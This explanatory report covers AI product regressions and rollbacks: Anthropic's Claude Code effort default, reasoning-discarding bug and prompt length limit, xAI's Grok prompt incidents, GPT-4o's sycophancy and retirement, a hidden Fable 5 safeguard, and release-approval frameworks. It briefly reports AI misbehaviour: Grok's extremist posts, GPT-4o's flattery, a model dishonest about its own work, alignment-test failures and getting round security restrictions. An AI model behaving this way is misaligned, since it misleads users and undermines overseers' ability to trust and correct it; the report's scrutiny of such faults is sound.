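Claude Code has an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. More effort usually produces better work but takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with effort set to high by default. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

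Anthropic made this change deliberately, after internal tests showed that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. It judged the loss acceptable, which it now calls the wrong tradeoff. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a news article from May 2026, is therefore not quite right to count the change among three issues that internal evaluations and staff use failed to catch. A loss that is small on most tasks can also be large on the hardest ones, and some of the angriest complaints came from people doing complex engineering.

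Anthropic announced the new default in a dialog box inside Claude Code. Boris Cherny, who leads the product, defended the decision in early April on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He called the new level "a sweet spot" for most users and explained how to raise it. One person replied that he hadn't known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the default could not be changed by people who paid for the Pro version of Cowork, another Anthropic tool, or by those using Claude's desktop version.

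Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April after users told it they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

### A bug that discarded earlier reasoning

While medium effort was still the default, Anthropic introduced a second problem. Each time a user sends a message, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, normally including the model's own earlier reasoning. To save computation, Anthropic temporarily keeps a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache. If the user is inactive for too long, the system deletes the copy and has to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives.

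In an example from Cherny, reported by InfoQ, a conversation of 900,000 tokens is left idle for an hour, and the next message could use up a significant part of the user's allowance. On 26 March Anthropic therefore shipped a change to remove old reasoning when someone came back after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to do this once and then keep all new reasoning as usual. Because of a bug, it did this at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

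Suppose Claude is tidying a payments program. It finds a file that looks useless, works out that the monthly invoices depend on it, and leaves it alone. The programmer goes to lunch, comes back and asks for more tidying. A few turns later, Claude can see that it left the file alone but not why, so it may repeat the investigation or delete the file. If the programmer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, the bug could remove even the reasoning for the current task. Users complained that Claude was forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools.

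Anthropic intended the change to save users' allowances, but the bug also kept altering the conversation, so the cached copy no longer matched and the system had to reprocess more text. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and internal use. The conditions that triggered the bug, which Anthropic calls "a corner case", were normal for some customers. When Willison read the report, he had 11 sessions waiting on his computer and had already closed dozens more. He estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. He is only one programmer, but it is common to leave work open over lunch or overnight. An automated test that starts a fresh session and finishes within minutes can't trigger the bug.

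Anthropic's employees use Claude Code for real work and might have noticed the forgetfulness themselves, but they often use a build with features under test rather than the version customers have. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company and affected how servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. Anthropic doesn't say whether the display change also protected most customers who worked from the command line.

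This differs from the GPT-4o case, where the testers had tried the update itself. Anthropic's staff may have been just as observant, but many of them never encountered the bug. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Afterwards Anthropic gave the faulty change to its automated code reviewer to see whether it could have caught the bug. The reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 with all the relevant code, but missed it when using Opus 4.6. The result is encouraging but limited, because the engineers already knew which change was at fault and which code the reviewer needed to see. Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

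### A length limit in the system prompt

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which Anthropic says makes it smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. Before releasing it on 16 April, the company added length limits to Claude Code's system prompt. The limits were 25 words between tool calls, and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Staff tested the new prompt for several weeks and found no regression in a set of evaluations.

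Anthropic's staff found the damage a few days after release, while investigating the other complaints. They used *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system to learn what it contributes. To apply this to a system prompt, a tester scores the model with the full prompt, then deletes a single line and scores the model again. If the score rises, the deleted line was probably harmful. The staff did this with a wider set of evaluations than before, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the instruction on 20 April.

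Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or say how many others it ran. The number matters because a team that runs enough noisy tests will probably see a drop in one of them by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, although Anthropic gives no margin of error for either. Users' role in finding this fault is less clear than in the other cases, because their complaints prompted the investigation but an automated test identified the harmful line.

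Removing one line at a time can also miss some effects. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, deleting either may change very little, because the other still applies. Testing every pair would solve this, but a prompt of 20 lines has 190 pairs. Anthropic says the length limit reduced quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so, as with the GPT-4o update, testing each change separately might not have been enough.

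Some users thought Anthropic had not gone far enough. InfoQ says one Reddit user "independently confirmed" that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after 20 April. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", come from instructions other than the length limit, so they don't show that Anthropic failed to remove it. The user had also written a script that made Claude check its work more carefully, and reported better results. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, though extra checking might improve the work under any prompt.

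### Complaints about slow acknowledgement

Anthropic published its second report on 23 April, seven weeks after it had lowered the default effort. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Later, she writes, it said it had made some changes for users' benefit and had listed them in its public changelog. Only after that did it describe the three faults. Several users said the company had "gaslit" them. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. He was glad of the report but thought "a month to get this out is crummy".

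Anthropic says that it began looking into complaints in early March but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. This is plausible, because people often complain that a model has got worse when it hasn't, and each fault affected different users at different times. It is a weaker excuse for the first few weeks, when the lower effort setting was the only one of the three changes in place. Anthropic had made that change itself and knew from its own tests that it reduced quality somewhat. The company had also given almost the same explanation in September 2025, when it promised better tools for investigating users' reports.

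Cherny's post in early April was honest but could still mislead. He was answering an analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who argued that Claude had become unfit for complex engineering. Cherny thanked her, explained the effort setting, and said that another recent change hid the model's reasoning from view but didn't reduce it. He didn't mention the bug that was discarding reasoning, which was still affecting customers. Anthropic's report doesn't make clear whether he or his colleagues knew about the bug by then. A user affected by it could have followed his advice, raised the effort setting and seen little improvement. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft whom Nolan quotes, complained of sloppy work and repeated mistakes even at maximum effort.

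Part of Laurenzo's analysis doesn't fit the final report either. She found that Claude's reasoning had already become about 67% shallower by late February, before the first of the three changes. Cherny suggested that hidden reasoning had probably distorted her data. He also mentioned that on 9 February Claude had switched to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic's April report doesn't list that switch among the causes. The switch may have done no harm, or the report may not cover the whole decline.

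Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had lowered quality to save it. Nolan reports that the company admitted demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, but said that the faults had specific technical causes. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ called the stated aim of reducing delays "a convenient excuse". Both the lower effort setting and the removal of old reasoning would have saved computing power, but those savings also help subscribers who are close to their usage limits, so the choice of changes doesn't show why Anthropic made them.

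Anthropic knowingly chose a setting that produced slightly worse answers, although it says it never intentionally degrades its models. As far as anyone has shown, that assurance is true of the models' weights, but customers who get worse answers have little reason to care which part of the product is responsible.

Outside engineers mostly wanted earlier warning. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains says that unannounced changes leave developers guessing whether the fault is in their code, their prompt, the model or their other tools. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre praises the detail in Anthropic's report, but says that during an incident developers most need to hear that someone is investigating, even before anyone knows the cause. Such a notice in March would have embarrassed Anthropic somewhat,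 but might have saved its customers days of checking their own work.

### The promises of 2025 and the failures of 2026

After the first incident, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations to distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also promised better tools for tracing complaints without weakening users' privacy. It had already added a test for unexpected characters.

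These remedies suited the faults of 2025, and some of them may have worked. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could confirm immediately that the API and serving software were working properly, whereas in 2025 it took weeks to find the faults there. But a test that sends prompts straight to a model bypasses Claude Code's effort setting, its handling of old reasoning and its system prompt. Anthropic doesn't say whether its continuous tests also ran through Claude Code. The promise to make better use of complaints seems to have helped less, since the company again spent weeks unsure whether users were reporting a real decline.

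Anthropic's promises of April 2026 concern the product around the model. The company said it would have more staff use the public build, run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised to apply instructions meant for one model only to that model. The length limit was meant to curb Opus 4.7's wordiness, but it also affected users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic will also give the code reviewer more of the surrounding code, and it has opened an X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions.

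Some of these measures would have helped more than others. Wider use of the public build closes an obvious gap, but engineers had tested that build and still missed the reasoning bug. To find it, they would also have had to return to old sessions on the same settings, as customers do. Anthropic's promised "soak periods" have a similar weakness. Staff had already tested the length limit for weeks, and more time with the same evaluations would probably still have shown no problem. The broader set of evaluations is a more convincing remedy because it did find the fault.

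Anthropic still expects to rely on users, and credits those who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the 2026 fixes possible. User feedback works best when someone is watching the model's output. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with Claude can see when quality drops and correct it, but in an automated pipeline the mistake may not show until "3 tasks downstream".

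## How a rollback is carried out, and what it cannot undo

A company that accepts an update has made its product worse can change the system prompt, which takes effect almost at once, or replace the model's weights on every machine, which can take a day. The quick methods tend to be crude, so a company may use one to limit the damage and a slower one to remove the cause, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

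### Editing the system prompt

New instructions in the system prompt are suited to correcting faults of tone, length or subject matter. They can counteract a tendency the model learned in training, but they don't remove it. OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's system prompt was therefore a stopgap.

A new prompt also fixes only the product that uses it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released that June, reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, and is working on the problem in training for later models. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API write their own system prompts, so they would not get that update automatically.

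Changing a product's prompt can damage the product as easily as repair it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users read Grok's prompt, which xAI had left visible, and found an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a senior engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), he said that "once people pointed out the problematic prompt we immediately reverted it" and that the system was working as it should.

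It failed again three months later. At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, someone changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and make it harder for employees to change them without review. xAI also promised to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

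These repairs are fast because a system prompt is easy to edit, but that also makes it easier to introduce the mistakes that need repairing. A company that requires weeks of tests before it changes a model's weights may let one person change the prompt in minutes, although either change can alter every reply.

### Changing a default or switching off a feature

Restoring a default is nearly as quick. Anthropic did this with Claude Code's effort setting in April 2026, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.2's Extended reasoning time that February. A default mostly affects people who have never changed the setting, which usually means most users. Restoring the old default can also bring back the problem the company was trying to fix. When Anthropic set effort back to high, users again had the longer waits that had led it to choose medium.

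Switching off a feature stops the fault before anyone knows its cause, but it also removes whatever the feature did well. In February 2024, Google paused image generation of people in Gemini, its AI assistant, after users posted historically inaccurate images, such as racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google began to restore the feature only in late August.

xAI switched off a whole bot. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025 it updated code that prepared X posts for Grok, and the update accidentally brought back old instructions. The Decoder reports that these led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones, and told it not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live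 for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. The company then removed the old code, reorganised the system around it and published the new prompt.

Musk first said, on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later blamed its own code and instructions. Disabling the bot was a sensible first step partly because the company didn't need to know which explanation was right. The episode also showed that publishing the prompt, the remedy from May, helps outsiders only if the published text matches what the software sends to the model.

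Within days xAI had to change Grok's instructions again, and it issued a new system prompt on 15 July. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), when people asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion and based its answer on that.

In the second half of 2026, companies were still withdrawing AI features soon after releasing them. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and a photo tool on Meta's Instagram lasted a week.

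### Reverting the software around the model

Engineers keep old versions of their code, so they can usually restore the previous one. This works well when the fault is a bug and they know which change introduced it. But the old code may have faults of its own, or other software may have come to depend on the new code. Removing code that looks unnecessary can also expose hidden faults. In Anthropic's compiler fault of August 2025, the workaround its engineers removed had been hiding a second problem.

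Sometimes a company replaces the faulty part instead of restoring the earlier version. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with a safeguard on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. When Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, it said a separate program would flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and requests aimed at copying the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer the flagged requests instead, and users would know whenever this happened.

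The system card described a fourth safeguard, which the launch post did not mention, against using Fable 5 to build other advanced language models. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* quotes the original wording, which said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by rewriting the user's request, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran (with "steering vectors"), or training a small addition to its weights. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

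Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* is therefore wrong to say that the restriction was missing from the model's documentation. Users were not told when it applied to them. A researcher who got a weak answer could not tell whether the problem was too hard, the request was unclear or Anthropic had deliberately made the answer worse. A Reddit user quoted by Gizmodo thought a refusal would have been fair, but called worsening answers without notice "taking your money and poisoning your code base".

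Anthropic backed down within two days. Willison (2026) reproduces its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard so that it could launch quickly with very few false alarms. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff", the same phrase it had used in April about Claude Code's effort setting. From that week, users would see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for a refusal.

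This made the restriction visible but left it in place, though Willison would have liked Anthropic to drop it entirely. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the visible version may also block more harmless work than the hidden one did. Anthropic later eased some of Fable 5's other safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), an update at the start of September cut interventions by 85% on medical or biology questions and, for some users, by roughly 60% per session on cybersecurity. Developers had complained about these interventions since the launch, when Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

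### Restoring earlier weights

If training caused the fault, the thorough fix is to restore the previous weights. For GPT-4o this took about a day, and the only reason OpenAI gave for the time was stability. OpenAI rolled back the update in stages, and Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a post from 29 April in which Altman said that free users were fully back on the old version and that he hoped paying users would be later that day.

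A delay like this is unsurprising because a popular service runs many copies of its model, and each copy of a large model fills the memory of several chips. To replace one copy, engineers stop sending it new requests, let it finish the replies in progress, load the old weights and check that it works. If they did this to every copy at once, nobody could use the service. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies and can spare 50 at a time. If each batch takes an hour, the whole job takes 20 hours. The company could go faster by keeping the old version loaded on spare machines, but it couldn't use those machines to serve customers in the meantime.

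The old weights also have to work with whatever else has changed since, including the system prompt. If the lab added an instruction to make a sycophantic model less agreeable, the same instruction may make the blunter earlier model cold, so the lab has to remove it when rolling back.

The alternative to a rollback is to correct the fault through training or instructions and release another update. This keeps the improvements that came with the faulty version, but users have to put up with the fault in the meantime, and the new update can introduce new faults. OpenAI still makes such corrections for flattery. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's release notes, has an entry for 29 October 2026 announcing that GPT-6 would be more concise and less flattering for users on the free and cheap Go plans. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did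 not change.

### Bringing back a retired model

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) writes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period and that the loss of GPT-4o became the biggest complaint about the launch on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. One commenter relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and did not need a model that was better at coding.

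The next day, Altman promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it in their menu again, but free users did not. Altman wrote that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever did retire the model.

OpenAI had kept GPT-4o running for developers, which probably explains why it could bring the model back so soon. A company that had already reassigned a model's servers to its successor would first have to find computing capacity for the old model.

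Some complaints that week were about GPT-5 itself rather than the loss of GPT-4o. The automatic switch that decided which version of GPT-5 should answer each question broke for part of launch day. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Bringing back GPT-4o did not fix the switch, which OpenAI had to repair separately.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that it brought GPT-4o back because some Plus and Pro subscribers said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company says this feedback shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share understates the model's following, since only paying customers could choose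 it.

OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, which was less than "plenty". It gave longer notice for other models that year, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 users and 90 for o3 users.

### How long the reversals took

The table shows the number of days from the start of the faulty change until the company had reversed it for most users. A blank means neither the company nor the reporters covering the case have given a clear answer.

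| Product and date | What changed | Who noticed | Days to reversal | Means used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Feb 2024 | Pictures of people | Users | | Feature switched off |
| Grok, Feb 2025 | System prompt | Users who read the prompt | | Prompt edited |
| GPT-4o, Apr 2025 | Weights | Users and OpenAI staff | 3 to the first fix, 5 to full rollback | Prompt edited, then earlier weights restored |
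| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Users | | Prompt edited |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | Model version | Automated monitoring | Under 7 | Earlier version restored |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that added old instructions | Users | Under 1 | Bot switched off, then code removed |
| ChatGPT, Aug 2025 | Removal of GPT-4o | Users | 5 | Retired model brought back |
| Claude, Aug 2025 | Routing of requests | Users | 30 | Serving software fixed |
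| Claude, Aug 2025 | Server configuration (corrupted output) | Users | 3 to 8 | Serving software reverted |
| Claude, Aug 2025 | Code for choosing tokens (compiler fault) | Users | 9 to 18 | Serving software reverted, then a different method used |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, Jan 2026 | Extended reasoning time | | 25 | Setting restored |
| Claude Code, Mar 2026 | Default effort | Users | 34 | Default restored |
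| Claude Code, Mar 2026 | Handling of old reasoning | Users | 15 | Bug fixed |
| Claude Code, Apr 2026 | Length limit in system prompt | Anthropic staff, after complaints | 4 | Prompt edited |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hidden limits on AI development | Researchers | 2 to the announcement | Visible safeguard substituted |
| Google Earth, summer 2026 | New AI feature | | 1 | Feature withdrawn |
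| Instagram, summer 2026 | New photo tool | | 7 | Feature withdrawn |

The rollback method explains little of the difference in how long faults lasted. Claude Code's lower default effort setting lasted longer than any other fault in the table, although a default is among the easiest things to change. Restoring GPT-4o's weights was slower, but it took one day of the five that fault lasted. Companies spent most of the time noticing the fault, believing the complaints and deciding to act. They responded within days when a single reply was enough to embarrass them, as with Grok's posts or GPT-4o's praise for a soggy cereal cafe. Slight losses of quality that affected only some requests or some kinds of work could last for weeks.

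Users noticed most of these faults first, but the cases are not a representative sample, because companies write at length about failures that have already caused an outcry. OpenAI's automated monitoring caught the o4-mini fault, and the only public account of it is one sentence in the release notes. There may be many similar faults that nobody outside the companies has heard of.

### What stays after the fault has gone

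A rollback changes only future replies. The Decoder illustrated its report on Grok with a screenshot of an extremist post, and changing xAI's code could not remove such screenshots from circulation. Researchers had already spent money on Fable 5's weakened answers. If Claude Code deleted a useful file because it had lost its earlier reasoning, Anthropic's bug fix did not restore the file, and the programmer might not yet have noticed it was missing. Rolling back ChatGPT also did not restore the job of anyone who quit during the last weekend of April 2025 because it had called the plan brilliant.

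A rollback can remove improvements along with the fault. OpenAI said in its release note for the April update that the update made the model better at solving science and mathematics problems and at choosing what to remember about users. Engineers can delete one bad line from a system prompt and keep the rest, but to remove the effect of a single reward signal from a trained model, they have to return to an earlier set of weights or train again without that signal. OpenAI did not go back further than the March version because it wanted to keep improvements.

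Some people will miss the version that the company withdraws. More users had preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o to the alternatives in A/B tests, so the rollback presumably disappointed some of them. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study which found that some users grieve when an AI companion gets a personality update. After the GPT-5 launch, Altman wrote in a post quoted by Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He also called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users depended on in their work.

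This can make a company keep a model whose faults it knows. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It then brought the model back partly because people missed its warmth. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison discusses, thought ChatGPT should be more careful with people who ask it how to run their lives, but that someone who already relies on it for such advice may suffer if that help vanishes without warning. A long notice period would make the loss easier for those users, but it would also leave vulnerable people with the riskier model for longer, and no company could reasonably wait when a fault is as serious as Grok's in July 2025.

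A company also can't withdraw a model once people have copied it. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. If someone finds a serious fault in one of them, OpenAI can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it can't delete the old copies or give them a new system prompt. Having their own copies also protects users from changes they don't want. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, OpenAI couldn't have taken it away from users who had downloaded it.

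### Dated versions for developers

Developers have a partial defence that ordinary ChatGPT users lack, because through the API they can often request a *dated version*, a copy of a model that the company labels with a date and promises not to retrain. They can also use a name that always points to the newest version. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI released its latest GPT-4o update to developers immediately as chatgpt-4o-latest and said the improvements would reach a dated model some weeks later.

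Suppose a shop uses a model to sort customers' emails into complaints, orders and questions, and its programmers have spent a month adjusting their instructions to make the sorting accurate. If the shop always uses the newest version, an update that makes the model chattier may cause it to add a friendly sentence to each label, leaving the shop's software unable to read the labels. A later rollback by the lab may then break the programmers' fix. If the shop instead uses a fixed version identified by its date, it can test the new model on old emails and switch when it is ready.

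Dated versions can also remain available after OpenAI removes a model from ChatGPT. GPT-4o stayed in the API when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, and OpenAI announced no change to the API when it removed the model again in February 2026. The same happened with GPT-5.5 in October 2026.

Choosing a dated version of a model fixes only the model, and much of what reaches the user depends on other things. Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025, for instance, affected API customers too. A company can also put a new safeguard in front of an old model, or withdraw a dated version entirely. US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its launch. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with an additional classifier that might block harmless requests.

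A dated model version also preserves old faults. A developer who had built on a sycophantic version would have kept getting flattering responses after the rollback removed them from ChatGPT, until someone at the developer's company noticed and switched to a version with a different date.

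## The rules for approving a release, and models held back under them

The leading AI companies have written rules for when to hold a model back, and some of these rules now have legal backing in California and the European Union. Most of them concern disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and few apply to the kinds of fault described so far. But in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a major release partly because the model was not honest enough about its own work.

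### Who approves a release at OpenAI

OpenAI has two main sets of rules. The older one is the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy that rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, even if it plans no release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The final decision lies with executives who also have to think about revenue and competitors.

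The second set of rules, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI's American operating company is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and its Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the European code. If the risks that remain after safeguards are too high, OpenAI must add more safeguards before it deploys the model. If the remaining risks are acceptable, it must record why, along with any foreseeable changes that would make that reasoning out of date.

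In November 2026 OpenAI described a further set of checks, which begin well before release. It divides a frontier model's development into three stages, which are research, use by staff, and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a detailed summary in Japanese, reports that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions, while others replay records of employees' coding work to see how the new model tends to behave. A public release requires more tests, and outside organisations also examine the most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decide against a release.

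In spring 2025, OpenAI's tests for deception rarely blocked a launch. By the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed an alignment evaluation that models of this class must pass before staff use them.

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind engineers produce in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and the company was still working on a framework for them. The paper does call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

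### How test results become a decision

The Frontier Governance Framework sorts most risks into three tiers. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model offers roughly the help available in public sources, or some technical assistance with known attack methods. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

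Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and compares the scores with preset levels. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI then looks at other evidence, such as red teaming by human experts or expensive tests by outside organisations. It treats the capabilities it finds in a single round of tests as a minimum, because someone with better tools or more patience may get more out of the same model. It has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

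OpenAI ultimately decides the tier by what it calls "holistic judgment". This is sensible, since a company that decided by score alone could get the tier wrong because of one badly designed test. But it means that an outsider who knew every score could not tell whether OpenAI had followed its rules. The framework also lets OpenAI decide whether to consult outside experts.

### Policies at other companies

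Other companies have similar policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found several recurring commitments. Companies say they will halt development if a dangerous capability appears before they have safeguards for it, test models thoroughly enough not to underestimate their capabilities, and test at stated times. They also plan for internal and external oversight and for regular policy revisions. METR notes that each company still has its own approach to risk.

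Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps its voluntary and legal commitments in separate documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, while a Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025 covers the company's duties in California, according to the news site TensorFeed. Google DeepMind has a voluntary Frontier Safety Framework but had published no separate document on legal compliance when TensorFeed compared the labs in 2026.

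TensorFeed argues that the split is useful because a company can edit a voluntary policy the night before a launch. Anthropic gave a similar reason for supporting the Californian law, which it thought would stop companies from quietly abandoning good practices when competition grew. OpenAI can still revise its own Frontier Governance Framework, however, and its legal department decides which updates are necessary. It must present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee, and it has 30 days after a change to publish it and explain why it was made. The public might therefore learn about a weaker rule only after OpenAI had released a model under it.

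### Everyday faults and routine updates

The Frontier Governance Framework covers severe harm, which includes any single incident where a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A sycophantic assistant would probably never reach that threshold. Even the mental health crises that the New York Times found among ChatGPT users were separate cases rather than a single incident.

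In practice, OpenAI applies the framework's harmful manipulation category to influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, rather than to flattery. It thinks monitoring after release is often a better defence against these campaigns than testing beforehand. The table compares the rules for different faults, using OpenAI's reading of the two legal regimes.

| Risk or fault | Does the framework for California and the EU cover it? | OpenAI's other rules on release |
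|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes, with three tiers | Preparedness Framework |
| Help with large cyberattacks | Yes, with three tiers | Preparedness Framework |
| Loss of human control over a model | Yes, though most of the tiers are exploratory | Alignment tests before staff use and before release |
| Influence campaigns | Yes, but OpenAI has no settled tiers | – |
| False reports about its own work, or acting without permission | Only as part of loss of control | Alignment tests before staff use and before release |
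| Sycophancy, invented facts, unreliability | No | The promises of May 2025 |
| A change of tone | No | The promises of May 2025, if the change amounts to a fault of personality |

Most user complaints fall under the last two rows. A regulator may have grounds to act if a company breaks its published framework on biological weapons, but if OpenAI ignores its promise to treat unreliability as a reason to block a launch, the most likely consequence is bad publicity.

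Routine updates also get lighter treatment. OpenAI may run "light touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, but the framework doesn't require them. For models under EU law, OpenAI must revise its published risk report if it has reason to think the original argument no longer holds, for instance because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer.

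The shorter-replies update from the first section would face almost no obstacle under these rules, because a model that answers in two paragraphs instead of six is no better at designing weapons. The rules would also have been poorly suited to catching Anthropic's faults of 2025 and 2026, because they are meant to detect new dangerous capabilities rather than the loss of ordinary ones.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

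OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, within weeks of GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but researchers had raised concerns during internal testing and it had done poorly on alignment tests.

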